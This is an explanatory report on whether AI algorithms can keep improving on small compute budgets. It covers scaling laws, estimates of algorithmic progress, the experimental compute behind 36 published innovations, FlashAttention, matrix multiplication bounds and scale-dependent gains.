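# Whether AI algorithms can keep improving without large computing budgets for experiments

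## The question and the measures used to answer it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in methods or data that reduces the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. It is one of two main reasons AI systems have become more capable, the other being that developers have used much more computation to train them. Examples of algorithmic progress include better filtering of training text and the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

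Finding such improvements takes people to think of changes and computers to test them on, and researchers disagree about which matters more. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a catastrophe destroys the world's data centres and leaves a small group of survivors with a few working chips and a copy of the published papers. They could rebuild the published algorithms at small scale, but could they also find better ones?

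One view is that algorithms could keep improving without large computing budgets for experiments, because a small team can think of an improvement and test it on a small model. Some recent evidence supports this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI assistance has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research by adding labour, and that a shortage of chips for experiments has not cancelled the gain. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about such shortages, though a shortage could still slow research later.

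On the opposing view, researchers can propose far more changes than will work, and only many large experiments can show which ones do. The research group Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If that is typical, adding researchers without adding chips helps little. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input to research can replace another. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of this elasticity for researchers and computation range from no substitution to easy substitution.

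### Training runs, loss and scaling laws

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. During a pretraining run, a computer feeds text to the model, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the parameters to make those tokens more probable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a predictor on a very large body of data. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the good attempts.

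Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. A model that always gives the true token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3.0, and one that always gives it 1 in 10 has a loss of about 2.3. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, on which these models score 20 and 10. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not account for reinforcement learning.

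The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text needs about 1.2×10^20 FLOP. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links such quantities to loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

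Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to finished training runs. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow, but each further reduction of the same size takes a larger increase in parameters or tokens than the last. With such a formula, a laboratory can train a few small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

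Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Experimental compute is what researchers use on test runs to find or check a better method, including ablations, which remove one component to see what it contributed. Both draw on the same hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. A laboratory can use little compute to train its final model after using a lot to find the method, and the published paper may report only the training compute.

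### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 8×10^20 FLOP and a new method reaches the same loss with 2×10^20 FLOP. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 4×, because the old method needs four times as much training compute to match it.

That number may not hold at other sizes. Each method can be drawn as a line on a graph of ability against training compute, where each step along the compute axis is a tenfold increase. In the simplest case the line is straight, C = k·log F + b, where C is ability, F is training compute, k is the slope and b is the height. A scale-independent improvement raises only b. The new line is parallel to the old one, so the horizontal distance between them, which is the gain, is the same everywhere. A scale-dependent improvement raises k, which makes the line steeper, so the gain grows as compute increases. The table compares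 the two using invented figures, in which the steeper line crosses the old one at 10^18 FLOP and has a slope only about 15% greater.

| Training compute with the new method | Gain when the lines are parallel | Gain when the new line is steeper |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 4× | 1× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 4× | 2× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4× | 4× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4× | 8× |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4× | 16× |

A team that tests only at 10^18 FLOP would adopt the parallel innovation and discard the steeper one, even though the steeper one is worth four times as much at 10^26 FLOP. Controlled experiments suggest that most of the gain measured in past algorithms came from steeper innovations.

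### Having an idea, confirming it and benefiting from it

"Finding a better algorithm" covers having the idea, confirming that it works, and training a useful model with it. These steps can need very different amounts of compute.

Researchers can have an idea for a better algorithm well before they can show that it works. Two examples are reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Epoch AI observes that people had, or could have had, both ideas while models were small. But either would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, and researchers had to scale up to learn whether they worked. Someone without chips could have proposed either method but could not have shown that it was better than many other proposals.

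Training compute can also limit how much a group benefits from better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case where ability rises in proportion to the quality of the algorithms, but only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, once compute stops growing, ability reaches a ceiling, however good the algorithms become. For example, a group that can only train at 10^22 FLOP gains no practical benefit from understanding perfectly how to train at 10^26 FLOP.

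The same limit also makes it easier to confirm that a change helps. A laboratory planning a 10^26 FLOP run has to know that the change still helps at that scale, but it can afford only far smaller tests. People who will never train anything above 10^22 FLOP can test the change close to the scale at which they will use it.

### What one small server can do

A convenient small budget is one server with eight H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and 40% of peak speed is a reasonable allowance. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the server delivers

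8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6×10^6 ≈ 8×10^21 FLOP a month,

or about 10^23 in a year. The largest training runs exceed 10^26 FLOP. The server would need about a thousand years for one of them.

The server can train the 1-billion-parameter model described above in about ten hours. A run of 10^19 FLOP takes less than an hour, so about 800 fit into a month. To learn whether a gain grows with scale, a team might train models with an old and a new method at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, which takes about eight days in all. Adding a pair of runs at 10^22 FLOP extends the comparison to eighty days. The server's owners can therefore screen hundreds of ideas on tiny models, or check a handful at the largest scale the server can handle.

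### How fast algorithms have improved

The study by Ho and colleagues is the usual reference for the years up to 2023. They fitted the scaling law above to 231 language models with published scores on three standard collections of text, but let the "effective" numbers of parameters and tokens grow exponentially with the calendar year, even if the real numbers stand still. This fitted growth is their measure of algorithmic progress. They estimate that the training compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of a little under 3 each year. Growth in compute contributed more to the models' improvement than algorithms did.

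The fit is weaker evidence about the shape of the gains than about their speed. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula. Three of them allowed different or changing exponents, which would make the lines steeper or shallower, and these three predicted held-out data almost as well as the version the team chose.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI collected them in a 2026 newsletter post that gives its author's own views. They include one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and several from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common scale of ability. All of them mainly concern pretraining.

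| Estimate | Central figure, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| The same work, direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| The same work, simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |

The ranges are wide mainly because there is little data. An estimate needs each model's training compute, release date and ability, but companies often keep the compute secret, and models soon reach the top of any one benchmark. Some researchers pick a level of ability and fit a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. With only a few models, the line can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed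 for the same performance would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

Statistical models avoid this but require stronger assumptions. One common assumption is that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one published estimate. When a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, the usual count leaves out the larger model's compute. The estimates also mostly omit post-training, for lack of public figures.

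Epoch AI's author estimates about 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives 2× to 6×. Tadepalli combines four estimates to get about 2.5×, giving most weight to the falling cost of running models rather than training them. The evidence allows for little more precision than saying that the improvement is severalfold each year.

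The newest data come from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Both better algorithms and larger training runs lower the loss, and plotting it against date doesn't show how much each contributed. A forum user, gw (2026), offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a delayed increase in compute almost together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample is small and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the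 comparison.

These rates don't show how much progress would continue if the chips were taken away, because everything that might have produced it was growing at once, including the number of researchers, the supply of chips and the size of models. Bengio and colleagues put the growth of training compute at about 5× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of hardware spending at about 2.5× a year for a decade, while each dollar bought about 1.5× more computation each year. Tadepalli cites staff growth at OpenAI of about 2.3× a year.

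Growing compute can also inflate the measured gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the year's gain appears to be about 3.3×. If the company instead tries its 2026 methods at the old budget of 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods would need only 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match the result, and the gain is 2.5×. Davidson expects the distortion to be small for companies that measure every few months, but it can be much larger over many years or for people whose budget has shrunk a thousandfold.

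An experiment at a constant small size gives a slower rate than most of the estimates above. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, then scored the models on fairly easy question sets. At 10^19 FLOP, they found a gain of 12.0× from better data and 3.7× from better models. Together, these multiply to about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year. The recipes were public, so the figure excludes any improvements that the leading laboratories did not publish.

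Some evidence suggests that progress does not need ever larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that abilities improved over the year before its post without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. But compute for experiments could have grown even though compute for final training runs barely did, so this does not show that ideas alone were enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. If so, methods that help small models may have been missed partly because few people with the skill to find them had a reason to look.

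## What it cost to find the innovations now in use

One way to learn how much experimental compute an improvement needs is to look up how much its inventors used. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) does this for 36 innovations in pretraining. Barnett started with two language models that anyone can download, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best open models when they came out in 2024, and their developers had described the training in detail. He listed the methods behind them, including those carried over from earlier Llama and DeepSeek models, and found the paper that introduced each one. Engineers therefore chose to build every method on the list into a leading model, whether or not other researchers cited it often.

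For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the paper, mostly by adding up the compute used to train every model, including those in ablations. He also estimated the researchers' hardware capacity from the number and type of their chips. The two figures can differ greatly because some methods need many chips at once but only for a few minutes. Some papers gave too little detail, and a few authors sent him figures.

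The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had a peak speed of about 85 trillion operations a second. Eight H100s are more than 90 times as fast. Training the models for their paper took a total of 4×10^19 FLOP.

### The same experiments on one server

At 40% of peak speed, the eight-H100 server performs 3.2×10^15 operations a second. Dividing Barnett's FLOP estimates by that speed gives the time the server would need to repeat each set of experiments.

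| Innovation | Year | Purpose | FLOP | Time on the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | A rule for adjusting parameters during training | 1.8×10^19 | 1.5 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | The basic network design | 4.0×10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | Encodes where tokens stand relative to one another | 9.6×10^19 | 8 hours |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Saves memory when the model generates text | 1.9×10^21 | 1 week |
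| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Divide a compute budget between parameters and text | 1.05×10^23 | 13 months |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Saves more of the same memory by compressing its contents | 1.56×10^23 | 19 months |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several coming tokens at once | 3.85×10^23 | Nearly 4 years |

If FLOP were the only limit, 24 of the 36 innovations would each take the server less than a month, and all 24 together would take about ten weeks. Another five would take between one month and a year each, and the remaining seven more than a year each. The reported experiments for all 36 add up to about 1.5×10^24 FLOP, which is nearly fifteen years of work for the server but less than 2% of a single 10^26 FLOP training run.

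The innovations that took little compute to find are mostly the older ones. Of the fifteen from before 2022, only tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips, would take the server more than ten days. Of the eight from 2024, seven would take at least eight months. The eighth, a method for spreading work evenly among the parts of a model, would take ten days.

Barnett measures the same trend across the list. Excluding innovations that needed almost no training, he finds that the FLOP per innovation grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year (1.44 to 2.76). A dollar bought only about 1.3× more computing speed each year, so falling prices explain only part of the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will come from researchers with about 1,000 H100s, and the median innovation that needs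 training will take 10^24 FLOP, or about ten years on the server. But developers used 10 to 100 times as much compute to train the largest models of 2025.

This growth may have happened because the easy discoveries ran out and each new one takes larger experiments, or simply because researchers had more chips and ran larger experiments on them. Barnett finds that the FLOP used for an innovation is correlated with the hardware its inventors had, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first. If the easy discoveries have run out, people with one server are too late, because others have already made the discoveries that were possible with so little compute. If researchers ran larger experiments only because they had the chips, people with one server could still make discoveries that better-equipped researchers would have made with more compute than necessary.

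### What a limit on compute would have excluded

Barnett then asks how many of the innovations would have been possible under a legal cap on compute, which some people have proposed to slow AI development. He counts the innovations whose reported experiments stay below a cap on total FLOP and, separately, below a cap on hardware capacity. A FLOP cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have excluded only about half of the innovations, and so would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

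Training GPT-2 took roughly 2×10^21 FLOP, about a week on the server. With that as the cap, 21 of the 36 innovations fall under it and 15 exceed it. Grouped-query attention is just under the cap, but several of the excluded methods exceed it by a factor of 50 or more, so a slightly different cap would not change the count much.

The hardware result rests on less data, because Barnett could find the hardware capacity for only 23 innovations. Thirteen of these needed less capacity than eight H100s provide, one needed almost exactly that much, and nine needed more. The other 13 innovations, for which he found no hardware data, include six of the seven that used the most FLOP, among them the Chinchilla scaling laws and multi-token prediction. If researchers with large clusters are less likely to disclose their hardware, as he suspects, the true share under the hardware cap is lower.

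A group with a single server would face both limits. Only 14 of the 36 innovations stay under both caps, even if we count SentencePiece, a program for splitting text into tokens, for which no hardware is listed. All 14 date from 2023 or earlier. But some of the methods excluded by the hardware cap only serve to make hundreds of chips work together, so a group with eight chips would not need them.

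These counts also give every innovation the same weight, so the transformer counts no more than RMSNorm, a simplified method for keeping the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Half of the innovations could therefore have contributed much more or much less than half of the progress.

### Costs missing from the papers

Published experiments account for only part of the computing used to make a discovery. Barnett points out that his totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration. If a team tests thirty designs and publishes one, the catalogue includes only the experiments reported with that one.

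The totals also leave out earlier work that an innovation builds on, as with grouped-query attention. When a transformer generates text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each of its attention heads, the parts of the network that draw information from earlier text. In 2019 a researcher proposed multi-query attention, which saves a lot of memory by having all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention generalises this by letting small groups of heads share a set. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the 2019 tests mainly used small models, for which memory was not a major concern, so the benefit was not obvious at first. The 1.9×10^21 FLOP listed for grouped-query attention covers neither those tests nor the larger models that later made the benefit clear.

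Developers also repeat experiments before they trust another team's method, and two pairs of entries show how much compute this can take. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used 6.6×10^22 FLOP to develop fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply a missing passage from the text on both sides of it. DeepSeek used 8.6×10^22 FLOP to check the method in 2024, about 30% more than the original work. For multi-token prediction, the original experiments took 3.85×10^23 FLOP and DeepSeek's own version took 1.74×10^23. Most entries have no figure for repeat experiments, even where several companies probably ran them.

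No one knows how much compute goes unreported on average, but we can use the catalogue to work out how much would change the result. The table below shows how many innovations would still fit into a month or a year of server time if each had taken 10 or 100 times the reported compute. The counts ignore any need for many chips at once.

| True cost compared with reported cost | Fit into a month | Fit into a year |
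|---|---|---|
| The same | 24 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| 10 times | 17 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
| 100 times | 13 of 36 | 18 of 36 |

Even if the reported compute is only a hundredth of the total, half of the innovations, 18 in all, would each take no more than a year on the server. But nine of those 18 needed almost no training, and the others are almost all early inventions such as the transformer and AdamW. Unreported compute matters much more for the newer innovations, which required more compute. If the true figure for multi-head latent attention were ten times the reported one, it would occupy the server for more than fifteen years.

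Other errors make the compute requirement look too high. The inventors had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Barnett expects that under a compute cap, researchers would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They could also run the same chips for longer. He therefore treats his totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed. A paper may include a large final run mainly to persuade other laboratories, and a group that trains only small models can skip that run.

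Barnett also suggests that strong caps on compute could lead researchers to look for methods that take less compute to develop and are more useful for small systems. A catalogue of the methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would include few of these, because the developers of both models had thousands of chips and chose methods suited to that scale. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Google have kept secret. Barnett notes that post-training has generally used much less compute than pretraining, so experiments on it may have needed less too, though he doubts that this will last as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

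### Universities and companies

Barnett attributes 29 of the 36 innovations to industry and 7 to academic researchers. Universities might have produced more of them if discoveries depended only on ideas.

Most of the academic innovations took little compute to find. The server could run the combined experiments for AdamW, RMSNorm and byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens from common letter sequences, in less than a day. Those for FlashAttention, which speeds up part of the transformer, would take just over two days. Warp specialization, which gives different groups of threads on a chip different jobs, needed almost no training. The other two academic innovations needed far more compute. For context parallelism, which splits a long text across chips, the researchers had hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s. Work on finishing a training run with high-quality text used 1.25×10^23 FLOP, which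 would take the server fifteen months.

It is hard to say how much of industry's lead comes from compute. Companies also employ more of the people who work on language models, and they tend to use their own inventions. DeepSeek, for example, developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. Nor do all inventions from companies require large experiments. The transformer came from Google, and the server could run its experiments in an afternoon. The academic entries show that people outside companies, usually running small experiments, have found methods that leading developers later adopted.

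### Improvements that need almost no training

Nine of the 36 innovations took so little compute to find that Barnett records it as negligible. One is SentencePiece, and the other eight change how chips carry out a calculation without changing its result.

ZeRO is a typical example. In the simplest way of training on many chips, each chip holds a full copy of the model, plus the extra numbers that training requires for every parameter. ZeRO divides this data among the chips, and each chip fetches what it needs from the others. The model learns exactly as before, but each chip needs less memory, so the same chips can train a larger model. ZeRO-Offload moves some of the data into the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper, and this could help people with only a few chips.

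Other methods on the list change the order of work. In pipeline parallelism, one chip computes the first layers of a model and passes the result to the next chip, which computes the following layers. A chip is idle while it waits for its neighbour. Two of the nine innovations are schedules that shorten this wait.

To check such a method, researchers run a few training steps with the old and new programs. They compare the results, which should agree apart from rounding, and measure the time and memory used. They don't need to train a model to the end, because its final loss would be the same.

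Several of the nine did need a lot of hardware, however. ZeRO's inventors had the equivalent of about 50 H100s, which at the time meant hundreds of older chips. The researchers behind fully sharded data parallelism, a later method similar to ZeRO, had the equivalent of 80. Researchers on two other methods had the equivalent of about 350 and 480. A program that coordinates hundreds of chips can fail in ways that never appear on the eight in a single server, for instance because the network between machines becomes too slow. Someone with one server could invent such a method and test its logic, but could not measure its benefit.

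### How FlashAttention works

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is a clearer example of progress on a small budget, because it speeds up computation even on a single chip.

Attention is the step in which a transformer computes how much each token should draw on every other token. The model produces a query, a key and a value for each token. For every pair of tokens, it multiplies one token's query by the other's key to get a score, s. It then turns each token's scores into weights that are proportional to e^s and add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values.

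For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head computes about 67 million scores. The usual program writes all of them to the chip's main memory, reads them back to compute the weights, writes the weights out, and reads those back to average the values. A modern chip does arithmetic much faster than it can read or write main memory, so it spends much of this time waiting for data. The chip also has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic circuits, but the full table of scores is far too large to fit there.

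FlashAttention avoids storing the table:

1. The program divides the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit into the fast memory.
2. It loads a block of queries and takes the blocks of keys and values one at a time, computing only the scores for the current block.
3. For each query it keeps the highest score so far, m, the sum of e^(s−m) over the scores so far, and the sum of the values, each multiplied by its e^(s−m).
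4. If a new block contains a higher score, m′, the program multiplies both sums by e^(m−m′) before adding the new terms.
5. After the last block, it divides the sum of values by the sum of weights.

The fourth step makes the method exact. Suppose a token has scores of 2, 1 and 3, the corresponding values are 10, 20 and 30, and the first block contains only the first two. After that block, m is 2, the sum of weights is 1 + 0.368 = 1.368, and the sum of weighted values is 10 + 7.36 = 17.36. The second block contains the score of 3, so the program multiplies both sums by e^(−1), or 0.368, which gives 0.503 and 6.39. It then adds 1 to the first sum and 30 to the second, and divides to get 36.39 / 1.503 = 24.2. Computing all three weights at once gives the same answer.

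During training, the program also works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the parameters. In this step, FlashAttention computes the scores again instead of storing them. This adds arithmetic but is faster overall because it requires far fewer reads and writes to main memory.

Anyone with one suitable chip can test all this in minutes by giving both programs the same random numbers and comparing the outputs. FlashAttention is still not one of Barnett's nine, because its inventors trained whole models to show how much time it saved in practice, and he counts 6.2×10^20 FLOP for that. Nobody needed those runs to confirm that the method gave the right answer. In all, Barnett classes 13 of the 36 innovations as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced.

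### Why these gains run out

Gains from using chips more efficiently are limited because a chip can't exceed its peak speed. If a server runs at 40% of its peak, better software could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Earlier estimates put algorithmic progress at around 3× a year or more, so even the maximum gain would equal less than a year of progress.

The maximum gain from speeding up one part of a calculation is even lower. If attention takes a third of the training time, making it infinitely fast would speed up training by only 1.5×. The gain is larger for long texts, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length.

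Using less precise numbers can raise the peak itself. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. But less precise numbers change the results slightly, and the errors might add up over a long run, so researchers have to train models to find out. The experiments for FP8-LM, a method of training with 8-bit numbers, took 1.08×10^23 FLOP, or about 13 months on the server. This approach also has a limit, because a number can't be smaller than one bit.

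### Algorithms established by proof

A method that reaches the same result with fewer operations could avoid the limit on chip speed. Mathematicians can sometimes prove, without experiments, that such a method works. Matrix multiplication is the obvious target because it accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a transformer.

Multiplying two n by n tables of numbers, called matrices, takes about n^3 multiplications by the ordinary method. In 1969 Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and showed how to combine them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Using the same method for each block multiplication, and repeating this on smaller and smaller blocks, reduces the total to about n^2.81. The lowest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*,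 Maier (2026) recounts how decades of work brought the best known value down to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

OpenAI proved in two steps that the exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. In October 2026 it published a proof that methods can get arbitrarily close to 9/4, and on November 24 it published a proof that none can do better. The November result covers matrices over any field, a number system that allows division. OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

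The faster method has no practical effect on training. The October proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm, but Pass calls it "galactic" because the constant factors hidden in its operation count are enormous. For two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, n^3 is about 860 times as large as n^2.25, so a constant factor of 860 would cancel the whole saving.

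The constants come from the construction. Pass starts by using c multiplications to get c + 2 products of polynomials, which makes some of the inputs slightly longer. With c = 10, each use saves a useful amount, but repeating it only lowers the exponent to about 2.37. With c = 100, the exponent can fall to about 2.26, but 100 multiplications yield only 102 products, so the algorithm has to apply the step many times, in many variables, to save a large amount. Like Strassen's algorithm, the result works on a fixed grid of blocks, but the grid is far larger than his two by two.

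Even Strassen's method is hard to run efficiently on AI chips. Applying it once saves an eighth of the multiplications but raises the number of block additions from 4 to 18. Chips such as the H100 have special circuits for ordinary matrix multiplication, but the extra additions have to run elsewhere on the chip and move more data through memory. Maier does not expect the new result, which concerns how operation counts grow with matrix size, to change practical computing.

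The November proof also limits how much computation this route can save. According to Maier, it shows that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, so no exact method can multiply the 8,192-square matrices with fewer than about a 1,700th of the ordinary number of multiplications. In theory, that leaves plenty of room for a method with small constants, if anyone can find one.

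Finding the proof took little compute in itself. An unreleased model at OpenAI wrote most of the manuscripts in the collection that contains the proof. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that, according to OpenAI, each selected result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 research questions, so this average, like the totals in Barnett's catalogue, leaves out the failed attempts. It also leaves out the compute used to train the model, which only a laboratory with a very large computing budget could have provided. Human mathematicians re-proved the faster method within weeks, but they already knew that 9/4 was possible and had OpenAI's argument to start from.

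## How much past innovations help when training runs are small

An innovation that helps train a very large model may help much less with a small one. Ho and colleagues' statistical study implies that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. A group with one server would get that full reduction if none of it depended on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether the gains depend on scale by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. At small scale, they could account for a reduction of less than 100×.

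### Reverting one component at a time

The team started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 400 times smaller than GPT-2. It replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. It then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

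| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position embedding | Fixed wave patterns that mark positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU, a simpler function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

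If these gains were independent of one another, they would multiply. To test this, the team built an early-style Transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55× as efficient, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. Over the whole period, multiplying all the gains predicts a 21.7× improvement over the best kind of network before the Transformer, but the team measured 7.9×.

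A likely reason is that the parts of a modern design suit one another, so putting in one old part hurts performance more than that part did in the design it came from. Multiplying the gains from published ablations therefore tends to overestimate the total. The size of the overestimate is less certain, because the team took 1.33× and 7.9× from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs gave 2.7× and 5.9×.

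Three kinds of innovation were hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better text collections and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×. This figure may be too high, since it assumes that the gains multiply, and it still leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

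### The gain as a function of compute

Scaling laws show how scale-dependent improvements could explain the missing factor. A model's reducible loss is its loss minus the lowest possible loss. Suppose a training run of C FLOP leaves a reducible loss of aC^(−α) with the old method and bC^(−β) with the new one. A larger α or β means the loss falls faster as compute grows.

To find the gain, we look for the smaller amount of compute, C′, at which the new method matches the old one:

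b(C′)^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

and the compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1−α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. With α/β = 0.75, for example, a tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.25, or about 1.8, and a 10,000-fold rise multiplies it by ten.

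In this formula, C is the old method's compute. If we use the new method's compute, C′, instead, the gain grows as (C′)^(β/α−1). In the same example, a tenfold rise in C′ multiplies the gain by about 2.2. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues report for large runs match their fitted curves only if compute means the new method's compute.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Before the Transformer, the best language models were LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer compares each token directly with all the earlier ones.

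Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, early-style Transformers and modern Transformers on the same web text. The models had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each kind. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the early-style Transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones, so most of the increase came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The ratio of 0.067 to 0.089 is 0.75, as in the example above.

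These final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. The eight-H100 server could repeat them in less than a day, so a small group can measure whether one design has a steeper slope than another. But Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance which two designs to compare.

The other scale-dependent change is in how compute is divided between parameters and training text. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 replaced this with about C^0.45, because large models built under the older rule had too many parameters and too little training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using the two formulas, without training any models.

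The table applies their published fits at three scales. The fits are rounded, so the gains are approximate.

| Training compute | Gain from both changes | Part due to dividing compute better |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 60× | 1.1× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 280× | 1.2× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1,300× | 3.4× |

### The estimate for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extend the curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a training run in 2023. At that size, they estimate a gain of 352× from the switch to Transformers, 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× from everything else, for a combined gain of about 3,360×. This is within a factor of 6.5 of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

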